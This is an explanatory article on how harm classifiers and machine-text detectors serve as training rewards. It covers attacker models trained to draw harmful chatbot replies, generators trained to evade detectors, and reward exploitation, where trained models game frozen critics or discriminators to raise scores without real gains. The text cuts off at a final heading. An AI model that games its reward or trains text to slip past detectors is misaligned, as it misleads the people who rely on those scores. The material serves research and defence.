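# Harm Classifiers and Content Detectors as Training Rewards for Attack Generators

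## How a classifier's score becomes a training reward

A harm classifier is a machine-learning model that scores a prompt or reply for toxicity, danger or policy violations. Companies use harm classifiers to screen chatbot prompts and replies. A content detector is a model that scores how likely a text, image, video or recording is to be machine-made. Schools, publishers and online platforms use content detectors to look for undeclared machine writing and faked media. Researchers can train a language model to raise or lower either kind of score. A classifier built as a safeguard can therefore help train a safer chatbot, but it can also help train a model that writes harmful prompts or one whose text passes for human.

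### From a score to a verdict

OpenAI's free moderation service is a typical harm classifier. It accepts text and images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, plus one overall flag, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). In its guide for developers, OpenAI suggests using the results to filter content, send a request for review or act against an account. For years, researchers measured toxicity mostly with a different service, Perspective API, which *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes as the field's de facto standard. Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

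Other harm classifiers are language models that anyone can download. The one described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) takes a conversation and a written safety policy as input. It outputs a label (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category such as violence or self-harm. For replies, it also indicates whether the chatbot refused the request.

A score becomes a verdict once someone chooses a threshold, the value above which an item counts as harmful. With a higher threshold, the classifier flags fewer harmless items but misses more harmful ones. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a classifier that checks a chatbot's answer sentence by sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0 percent of harmful answers and 28.5 percent of harmless ones.

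The rule can be more complex than a single cut-off. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a classifier that computes the probability of harm after every token (a word or word fragment). The system stops the reply if one token reaches 0.975 or two tokens in a row reach 0.70. Isolated spikes would trigger a single moderate threshold, and a rule that required a long run of high scores could not catch a harmful answer three tokens long.

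Where the line belongs also depends on whose policy applies. The Qwen Team tested its largest classifier in a strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items flagged. On the Aegis benchmark, strict mode scored 91.4 and loose mode 76.0. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which uses a different definition of harm, strict mode scored 68.8 and loose mode 81.3.

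Content detectors work similarly. Some are trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others need no such training and use the probabilities a language model assigns to a text, since machine-written text tends to consist of words that a language model rates as likely. Detectors use different scales, and a higher score can indicate either human or machine writing, depending on the product. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares several detectors. Binoculars flags a text as machine-written when its score falls below 0.85. For the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, the paper counts a text as flagged when the reported machine-written fraction exceeds 0.5.

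### How researchers grade a detector

At any given threshold, a detector has a true-positive rate, which is the share of machine-made items it flags, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of human items it flags. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds gives a curve, and AUROC is the area under it. *WaveDetect* (2026) gives a more intuitive definition of AUROC as the chance that the detector ranks a random machine-made item as more machine-like than a random human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector ranks the human item as more machine-like more than half the time.

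AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks texts, so it doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. If every machine text scores 0.4 and every human text scores 0.1, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags none of the machine texts.

For this reason, researchers often also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that, for example, 1 percent of human texts are falsely flagged, then measure the share of machine texts the detector catches. They keep the false-positive rate low to avoid labeling a person's own writing as machine-made, which *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) calls "highly undesirable".

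Detectors with similar AUROCs can catch very different shares of machine texts at a fixed false-positive rate. *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the public leaderboard of RAID, a large benchmark of human and machine texts. On RAID's unaltered texts, the detectors Binoculars and RADAR have AUROCs of 0.844 and 0.819, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Binoculars catches 69.5 percent of the machine texts and RADAR catches 48.1 percent. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for comparing detectors, likewise found large gaps between several detectors' results on measures that need a threshold and their results on measures that do not.

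A threshold fixes a detector's false positive rate only for the kind of human writing used to set it. Li and colleagues set their detector's threshold using only human texts and aimed for a rate of 1 percent, but the actual rate was 1.6 percent on their validation texts and 5.5 percent on texts of 192 words or fewer.

### The training objective

To use a score as a reward, researchers fit it into an objective that has become standard for adjusting language models. Let x be a prompt and y the text that the model writes in response. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training writes y, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the original, untouched model would have written it. The reward r(x, y) is the number that training pushes the model to increase. Training looks for the π that maximises

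E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over many prompts and the model's outputs for them. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the model's own outputs. It is zero when the model has not changed, and it grows as the model favours text that the original would seldom have written. The weight β sets how much reward is needed to offset a given amount of drift.

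Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with an ordinary classifier in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a small model to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then used its log-odds (its raw score before conversion to a probability) as the reward for GPT-2, an early language model, which had to continue passages from books. They explain that without the penalty, this reward would lead to incoherent text. With the penalty, the text stayed readable and the score rose. But the score only loosely matched what people meant by a cheerful continuation. In 77 percent of cases, human raters preferred the output of a second model, whose reward came from people's comparisons of continuations.

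A classifier is reliable only on text resembling its training data, and training a model to maximize the score pushes it toward other kinds of text. Researchers call it reward exploitation when a model raises its score through the classifier's errors without gaining the quality the score was meant to measure. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives this as a main reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the text on which the reward is accurate. The paper adds that the penalty preserves variety, since without it a model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

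The objective has an exact solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the original model writes two outputs equally often, and one has reward 1 and the other reward 0. The ideal trained model writes the first about 2.7 times as often as the second if β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often if β is 0.1. An output with zero probability under the original model keeps zero probability however high its reward, so ideal training only reweights what the model could already write. Real training runs get only part of the way to this solution. Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap after two million sampled continuations, although longer training closed most of it.

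Text consists of discrete tokens, so nobody can compute directly how a small change in the model would alter the classifier's score. Reinforcement learning, one of two common solutions, works by trial and error. The model writes outputs, the classifier scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This requires only the scores, not knowledge of the classifier's internals. The standard algorithm has long been proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A later one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several outputs for the same prompt and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

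Preference optimisation replaces trial and error with a fixed set of pairs. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each pair holds a preferred and a rejected output for the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method, rearranged the exact solution to express the reward as β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared, so training becomes an ordinary classification problem in which the model learns to make the preferred output more probable, relative to the original model, than the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the comparison with the original model maintains the KL constraint without a separate term. Rafailov and colleagues had human preferences in mind, but a classifier can also rank the pairs.

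### Two opposite uses

Developers use harm classifiers as rewards for safety training, giving a higher reward for a lower harm score. The Qwen Team did this with a small chatbot and an algorithm closely related to GRPO, giving a reward of 1 when its classifier labelled the output safe and 0 otherwise. The test prompts were mostly harmful requests. With the chatbot's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of answers that a separate classifier rated safe rose from 64.7 to 100 percent, but refusals also rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. The classifier was right to label refusals safe, but the reward left out everything else that people want from a chatbot. A second reward, which added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, produced 98.1 percent safe answers and only 5.3 percent refusals.

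An attacker model is a language model trained to write prompts that draw harmful replies from another model, the target. Its reward runs in the opposite direction, rising when a judge finds the target's reply unsafe. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a setup in which the attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge scores the answer. The judge can be an off-the-shelf harm classifier such as OpenAI's moderation model or Perspective. Red teaming, or attacking a system to find its failures, serves a defensive purpose, and the successful prompts can be used in the target's next round of training.

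A generator trained to evade a content detector is rewarded when the detector does not flag its output. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) had a language model write two continuations of each prompt and used a text detector to pick the one that looked more human. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer that continuation.

If h is a text's harm score and d is its score for being machine-written, safety training gives a model a reward of −h for its own reply. An attacker model gets +h for the target model's reply, and a generator trained to evade detection gets −d for its own text.

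The classifier's errors matter differently in the two cases. An attacker model can collect reward from false positives, harmless replies that the classifier flags, without finding anything useful. An early version of the classifier that Lenin and colleagues built had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the reply. It correctly handled only 13.9 percent of pairs containing one safe and one unsafe reply to the same prompt. An attacker model trained on that score could earn reward with alarming prompts even if the target model refused every one. An evading generator, by contrast, aims for false negatives. Its text may pass the detector without being any more human than before.

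Flipping the sign of a reward can turn a safeguard into its reverse. Ziegler and colleagues did this by accident while training GPT-2 to write text that people would rate as positive. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model pursued low ratings while keeping to natural language. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished. Staying close to natural language kept the output fluent, as it would have under the intended objective, so the text was "maximally bad" rather than incoherent.

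Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company, later made the same reversal on purpose. It changed software that penalised toxicity to reward it instead, and within hours had 40,000 candidate molecules, none of which it physically made, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Urbina, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

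In both cases, the people who flipped the sign owned the classifier. Publishing a detector or selling access to its scores lets outsiders do the same. Nicks and colleagues liken their training to one round of generator improvement in a generative adversarial network, where a generator learns to fool a classifier, called the discriminator, which keeps retraining on the generator's latest output. A published detector can provide the signal that trains the generator, but whether that makes it a discriminator depends on how much a generator can learn from a fixed detector and whether anyone retrains the detector in response.

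## What a fixed detector can teach, and what a retrained one can

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator, train against each other. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. A published content detector does a discriminator's job, except that it stays fixed while a generator trains against it. How much that matters depends mostly on how accurate the detector is, including on kinds of text that did not exist when its developers trained it.

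### The adversarial loop

The generator G turns random noise z into an item G(z). The discriminator D gives any item x a number D(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that x is real. Both networks train on one objective:

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real items and the second is over generated ones. Updates to the discriminator increase the total, which is highest when real items score near 1 and generated items score near 0. Updates to the generator decrease the total, which is possible only if the generator produces items with higher scores.

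The discriminator and the generator take turns updating. The discriminator receives a batch of real items and a batch of generated ones and changes slightly to separate them better. The generator then produces a new batch and changes slightly to raise its scores. Goodfellow and colleagues made one discriminator update per generator update, though their method allows more discriminator updates. Early in training, generated items are so easy to spot that log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat and gives the generator only a small gradient to learn from, so they suggest having the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead.

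For a generator that holds still, the best discriminator has a simple formula. Let p(x) be the probability that a real source, such as a human writer, produces x, and q(x) the probability that the machine does. Each x contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the objective. The derivative with respect to D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)), which is zero when

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

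A text that humans write four times as often as the machine does therefore scores 0.8. Against this ideal discriminator, the objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they match. The generator does best by reproducing p exactly, and D(x) is then 0.5 for every text.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the loop reaches this point if the discriminator becomes optimal at every step and the generator can adjust its output distribution directly. In practice, training adjusts the networks' weights instead, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proof, which relies on convexity, does not cover this case. The 2014 paper also warns against training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator, because the generator may collapse onto too few outputs.

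### One round against a perfect detector

Training against a fixed detector is an extreme case of that warning, since the discriminator never updates. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that if only the reward counts, the optimal model produces the single highest-scoring text every time, even when the reward is flawless. Adding a KL penalty changes the optimal model, which with the right reward matches p exactly.

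To see why, write the training objective as sums, with q for the original model's distribution for some prompt and π for that of the model in training:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/q(y))

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (q(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

Let Z be the sum of q(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and let π*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The quantity then equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is π*. Rafailov and colleagues developed DPO from this exact solution. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

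Now let the reward be a perfect detector's log-odds that a text is human. From the formula for D, these are log(D/(1 − D)) = log(p/q). At β = 1,

π* ∝ q · exp(log(p/q)) = q · (p/q) = p

One round of training against a perfect fixed detector would make a model's text statistically identical to human text, provided the model could already produce everything humans write.

Suppose only three texts exist, A, B and C. Humans write them with probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the machine with q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The log-odds are about 0.92, 0 and −0.92. At β = 1, training multiplies the machine's probabilities by 2.5, 1 and 0.4, which gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the human distribution. At β = 0.5, the multipliers are squared, and after rescaling the result is about (0.77, 0.18, 0.05), so the model writes A much more often than people do. At β = 2, the result is about (0.34, 0.32, 0.34), which is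 only part of the way to the human distribution.

Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, applied the identity to image generators. They trained a discriminator to separate real images from a generator's output, froze it and used its log-odds as the reward. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of a generator called SiT fell from 9.38 to 2.62; FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. Scores also rose on four models of human preference not used in training. Results were best with β between 0.1 and 0.2, rather than at β = 1. At 0.05 the images covered less of the variety of real ones, and at 0.025 the generator had overfitted to the reward.

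Their discriminator used features from a frozen image network instead of raw pixels, so even ideal training would match only the distribution of those features and leave other differences between real and generated images uncorrected. Text detectors have the same limitation. If a detector responds only to vocabulary, training against it does not reward a model for copying the way people build an argument.

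In similar earlier work on language models, Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) found in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* that classifiers could reliably tell a model's output from real text if they had access to the model's training data. They then built such classifiers into the generation process, which improved the fit to real text and the ratings from human evaluators.

### When the detector is wrong

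Real detectors make mistakes, and adding a fourth text to the example shows the effect. This text is a string of nonsense that no human writes and that the machine produces once in a thousand outputs. A perfect detector would give it extremely low log-odds, but this one gives it 8. Since exp(8) is about 2,981, the weight of the nonsense at β = 1 rises from 0.001 to about 2.98, while the three ordinary texts have a combined weight of about 1. The nonsense now makes up about 75 percent of the output. This is reward exploitation, but it is not a failure of the training algorithm, because this model is the optimum for that reward.

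At β = 1, and with correct scores elsewhere, a wrongly scored text with probability q makes up half the output once its log-odds reach log(1/q). This threshold is 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million. Rarer nonsense therefore needs a larger scoring error to do damage, but in real text there are a vast number of different strings that a detector might score wrongly.

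With a stronger KL penalty (β = 2), nonsense makes up only about 5.5 percent of the output, but the ordinary texts stay well short of the human distribution. At β = 0.5, almost all of the output is nonsense. Nicks and colleagues saw this pattern with GPTZero. As they lowered β from 5 to 0.05, the detector's AUROC on the trained model's text fell from 0.16 to 0.06, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 9.5 to 29.8 and its output became nonsensical.

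Whether the penalty can contain such errors in general depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large ones become rare more slowly than exponentially, some models can reach arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty, with no gain in real quality. If errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty leads to real improvement. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which is encouraging, but they did not study machine-text detectors.

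### What retraining adds

In the example, only a change to the detector removes the error. Suppose its developer retrains it on the new output. Three quarters of the machine texts are now nonsense and none of the human texts are, so an ideal retrained detector gives the nonsense very low log-odds. The machine's ordinary texts already occur in the same proportions relative to one another as in human writing, so they all receive the same log-odds, about 1.4.

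The result of the next round depends on which model the KL penalty measures drift from. If it is the current model, another round at β = 1 gives exactly p. If it is still the original model, equal rewards for A, B and C return the model to its starting distribution, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). This removes the nonsense but also undoes everything the model learned in the first round. A detector retrained only on this latest output would have no examples of nonsense and might lose the ability to recognize it, so the cycle could repeat.

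Such cycles do occur in practice. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which trains language models partly on a discriminator's judgement, describes cycling and forgetting as common failures of adversarial training and counters them by mixing older outputs into the discriminator's training data. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why that mixture matters. The reward a discriminator provides depends on which of the generator's outputs it trained on.

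Several experiments have compared frozen and retrained judges. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) used a critic, a network that predicts whether an answer is correct, to train a model on an arithmetic puzzle. With the critic frozen, its score for the model's answers climbed from about 3 log-odds units to over 80, while the true success rate fell from 78 percent to 0. Training the critic on more data beforehand did not help. Retraining it after every update to the model kept its scores realistic.

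Models often exploit length to raise their reward. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a model learned to imitate a stronger one using a discriminator that told their answers apart. It began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps when the discriminator was frozen, but remained stable for thousands of steps when the two were trained together. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports a similar problem with a frozen discriminator that judged text by length and topic. The discriminator's AUROC fell to 0.094 and 0.057 in two settings, meaning it almost always ranked the model's answers above the human ones. Continually refitting the discriminator suppressed the problem, although the paper does not claim that this would stop other exploits. Runs that began from an instruction-tuned model stayed close to human lengths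 even with a frozen discriminator.

The pattern extends to video. *CoRe* (2026) tracked the gap between a reward model's scores for generated and real videos. The gap grew when the reward model was fixed and stayed near zero when it was updated 5 to 10 times for each generator update.

But retraining does not always stop exploitation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which deals with counselling and creative writing, exploitation continued after the reward model was retrained on the tricks that the model being trained had discovered. Retraining raised the reward model's accuracy only from 78.48 to 78.61 percent. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), exploitation did tend to shrink over successive rounds of fresh human feedback and retraining, but so did the gain from each round.

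One likely reason for the mixed record is that correct labels are harder to get for some models than for others. A developer who retrains a content detector knows which texts came from the machine, so every new exploit is already labelled. For a harm classifier or a model of human preference, someone has to judge the new outputs.

### How well any detector can do

Retraining has limits too, because no detector can separate two identical distributions. The total variation distance (TV) between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of texts. For a short list of texts, it is half the sum of the absolute differences. Since a detector at a given threshold flags some set of texts, its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. The area under the best curve this permits gives a ceiling:

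AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived this bound in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* In the three-text example, TV is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3 and the ceiling on AUROC is 0.755. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, no detector could catch more than 31 percent of the machine's texts. The best possible detector, which ranks texts by q/p, reaches an AUROC of 0.695, though some other pairs of distributions meet the ceiling exactly.

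Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection gets harder as language models improve, because better models imitate human text more closely. Nobody can measure total variation distance (TV) directly over all possible texts, so they sorted tokens into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in GPT-2's output and in web text. The estimated distance shrank as the GPT-2 models got larger, which is modest support for a claim about language models in general.

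The ceiling applies to the best detector for a generator's current output, and that detector may be very different from the one the generator trained against. The figures for the models in the example are below.

| Model | Shares of A, B, C and nonsense | TV from human text | AUROC of the fixed detector | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
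| Perfect detector, β = 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Perfect detector, β = 0.5 | 0.77, 0.18, 0.05, 0 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Detector with one error, β = 1 | 0.13, 0.08, 0.05, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

The model that exploits the fixed detector's error does best against that detector, but a retrained detector could spot its text more easily than the original model's text. An AUROC far below 0.5 is a warning sign in itself, because text that matched human writing would give 0.5.

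Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the ceiling is too pessimistic when a detector can examine several texts from the same source. For n independent texts, the total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless p and q are identical. In the example, the best AUROC for telling the original machine from a human rises from 0.695 with one text to about 0.95 with ten. The number of texts needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so if a model halves its distance from human writing, the detector needs about four times as many. Texts that depend on one another, such as passages on the same topic, carry less new information, so the detector needs more of them.

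Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea with a simple classifier based on word counts. Giving it two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* that the amount of text available depends on the application. A platform can look through hundreds of posts from a suspected bot, but a teacher may have only one essay.

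The argument implies that a generator can evade a detector on individual texts and still be identifiable from a batch of them. The β = 0.5 model produces only texts that humans also write, and on average the fixed detector scores them as more human than real human texts. But about 38 of every 50 texts from the model would be A, compared with about 25 of every 50 from a human writer, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

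### Why a robust detector may teach more

A detector's accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor guide to how much a generator can learn from it. Beltran-Velez and colleagues also trained a discriminator from scratch, without the frozen image features. It distinguished real images from generated ones with 95 percent accuracy, yet it was the least useful of the four designs they compared for training a generator. They suspect that such discriminators can rely on artefacts unrelated to whether an image looks right.

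*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) showed that a robust classifier can guide changes to an image better than an ordinary one. Changes too small for people to see can alter an ordinary classifier's output. To make a classifier robust, researchers train it on the worst small change they can find for each image, rather than on the image alone. Santurkar and colleagues altered images step by step to raise a robust classifier's score for a chosen category, and features of that category appeared, such as stripes when they turned horses into zebras. With an ordinary classifier, the same procedure produces changes that are "imperceptible and meaningless", according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022).

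After this training, invisible changes can't move the score much, so raising it a lot requires a visible change, which is more likely to involve features that people would recognise. The classifier did not have to be especially accurate for this to work. The one behind the most varied images chose the right category out of 1,000 only 45 percent of the time.

Robust classifiers could still be exploited. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the generated images beat those of BigGAN, a leading GAN of the time, on the Inception Score. This score rewards images that another classifier recognises with confidence. The images did far worse on FID, where lower is better, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are essentially adversarial examples, inputs built to fool a classifier, and that these tend to fool other classifiers too.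 One of their robust horse-and-zebra classifiers had also learned to rely on backgrounds, so raising its score did not meaningfully change the animals. This closely resembles content detection, where the classifier also has only two categories and may separate them by a superficial cue.

The argument is less certain for text, because any changed word is visible and there is no agreed equivalent of a tiny change to a pixel. It still suggests that hardening a detector against simple tricks has a drawback, since a generator trained against that detector may have to learn something real about human writing. Nicks and colleagues found some support for this in text, where generators trained against stronger detectors were generally better at evading other detectors too.

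### Two senses of "becoming a discriminator"

A published detector can become a discriminator in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, the fixed detector serves as the reward, and the trained generator also does better against held-out detectors. If the generator improves only against the detector it was trained on, it has probably learned little beyond that detector's mistakes.

In the strong sense, the detector's developer also retrains it on the new generator's output and releases the new version, and someone trains the next generator against that. GAN training follows the same loop, but a GAN's discriminator updates within seconds, so the generator has little time to exploit a flaw, while a released detector might stay unchanged for months. Also, a single team runs both halves of a GAN, whereas here the developer may not want to help and may keep the retrained version private.

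Transfer to other detectors does not by itself show that text has become more human, because detectors trained on similar data can share the same blind spots. Retraining a detector on the generator's own output is a harder test. If the detector quickly learns to recognise the text, the earlier success came largely from exploitation or overshoot. If it still often fails, even with many texts from the same source, the generator has moved closer to human writing.

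## Training attacker models on harm classifiers

An attacker model's reward depends on how a harm classifier scores the target model's replies. A high score can come from a real weakness in the target model or from a classifier mistake, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

### One training step

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) introduced this form of training. In each step, the attacker model samples a batch of prompts, the target model replies, and the classifier scores each prompt x and reply y. The score is the reward r(x, y), the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is harmful. The update then makes the attacker more likely to generate prompts whose reward is above an average or predicted reward, and less likely to generate the rest. The target model and the classifier stay fixed.

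Suppose the attacker model writes four prompts and the replies score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.3, so the update makes the first prompt more likely, with a weight of 0.6, and each of the others less likely, with a weight of 0.2. If the target model refuses all four prompts and every reply scores 0, the weights are all zero and the attacker model learns nothing. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* and discard such groups as uninformative. A target model that almost always refuses therefore gives an attacker model very little to learn from.

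Perez and colleagues used −log(1 − r) as the reward instead of the classifier's harm score r. A score of 0.9 gives a reward of about 2.3 and a score of 0.99 gives about 4.6, so raising the score from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.9. The formula therefore favours replies with harm scores very close to 1. The researchers also penalised outputs that were not questions and added a KL penalty.

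Their attacker model and target model, a chatbot, were both based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. For the classifier, they trained a smaller Gopher model on a public collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. They had found existing classifiers such as Perspective API inaccurate for this purpose because these did not take in the earlier part of the conversation.

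Without any training, the attacker model wrote half a million questions, and 3.7 percent of them drew replies that the classifier called offensive. After reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty, the rate was over 40 percent, but 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible". With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by people paid to provoke a chatbot.

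The machine-written questions also revealed failures that people had missed. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases most likely to appear in an offensive reply, and 37 of them did not appear in the human-made collection.

*No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) repeated the experiment on a small scale with models that anyone can download. The attacker was a version of GPT-2, the target was the chatbot BlenderBot, and the classifier came from ParlAI, a public toolkit for dialogue research. Reinforcement learning raised the share of offensive replies from 42.05 to 68.91 percent. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the wording of the prompts overlaps, rose from 50.96 to 59.48, and 83 percent of the prompts shared one sexual word. That word was already common in the examples used to prepare the attacker, and training increased the model's tendency to use it.

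Reinforcement learning helped much less when Srivastava and colleagues started from a weaker attacker model, raising the rate at which its prompts drew offensive replies from 3.71 percent to just 4.15 percent. The stronger attacker model's prompts also drew offensive replies from two other chatbots, at rates of 74.49 and 44.90 percent. But the same classifier graded all three chatbots, so a classifier error could look like a weakness they share.

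### Why the prompts grow alike

Korbak and colleagues showed that when only the reward counts, the optimal model writes only its highest-scoring text. If one prompt succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent, the attacker model with the highest expected reward writes only the first, though a tester would want to know about both. If a thousand prompts tie for the highest score, the expected reward is the same whether the attacker model writes all of them or only one.

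*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why attacker models repeat a few successful prompts. Maximising reward makes the attacker model less and less random, and the objective does not reward it for trying new prompts. Without that reward, even an attacker model that stays somewhat random can keep choosing among the same few prompts.

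A stronger KL penalty preserves variety but keeps the attacker model close to the original model, which may be bad at writing attacks. Hong and colleagues tried several values of β, the penalty's weight, and found none that gave both the variety and the success rate they wanted.

An attacker model can start repeating itself even when its prompts fail. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker model to write prompts that would make GPT-2 produce toxic text. When they left out a reward for variety, its prompts consisted almost entirely of two common words, and none of them produced toxic text. In a second experiment, on false statements, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

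### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues added two kinds of bonus to the usual objective:

E[R(y) − β · KL − λ₀ · log π(x) + λ₁ · B₁(x) + λ₂ · B₂(x)]

R(y) is the classifier's score for the reply, π(x) is the probability that the attacker model writes prompt x, and the λs are weights. The log π(x) term is an entropy bonus, which keeps the attacker model random by rewarding it for writing prompts to which it assigns a low probability. B₁ and B₂ are novelty bonuses. B₁ falls when a prompt shares word sequences with earlier prompts, and B₂ falls when its meaning is close to theirs, as measured by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

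Entropy and novelty differ because only novelty depends on what the model generated before. An attacker model that picks at random from the same 50 successful prompts has the same entropy throughout training, even though it finds nothing new. Its novelty bonus falls as it repeats those prompts, until an untried prompt gets a higher reward.

In the experiments, the entropy bonus alone made the attacks slightly more varied in meaning but not in wording. The bonus for new wording increased both kinds of variety, and all three bonuses together gave the most variety without lowering the success rate. Sampling more randomly from an ordinary attacker model also increased variety, but much less.

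Hong and colleagues' attacker model, trained with novelty bonuses, elicited toxic text from GPT-2 about as often as a model trained without them. It was more successful than that model against two models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because successful prompts were harder to find there and exploration helped. The method still requires tuning the novelty weights so that the bonuses do not outweigh the main reward.

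Hong and colleagues then targeted Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model with extensive safety training. Meta had reported that the model gave no toxic replies to an existing set of test prompts. The new attacker model, a GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts that led to replies counted as toxic.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

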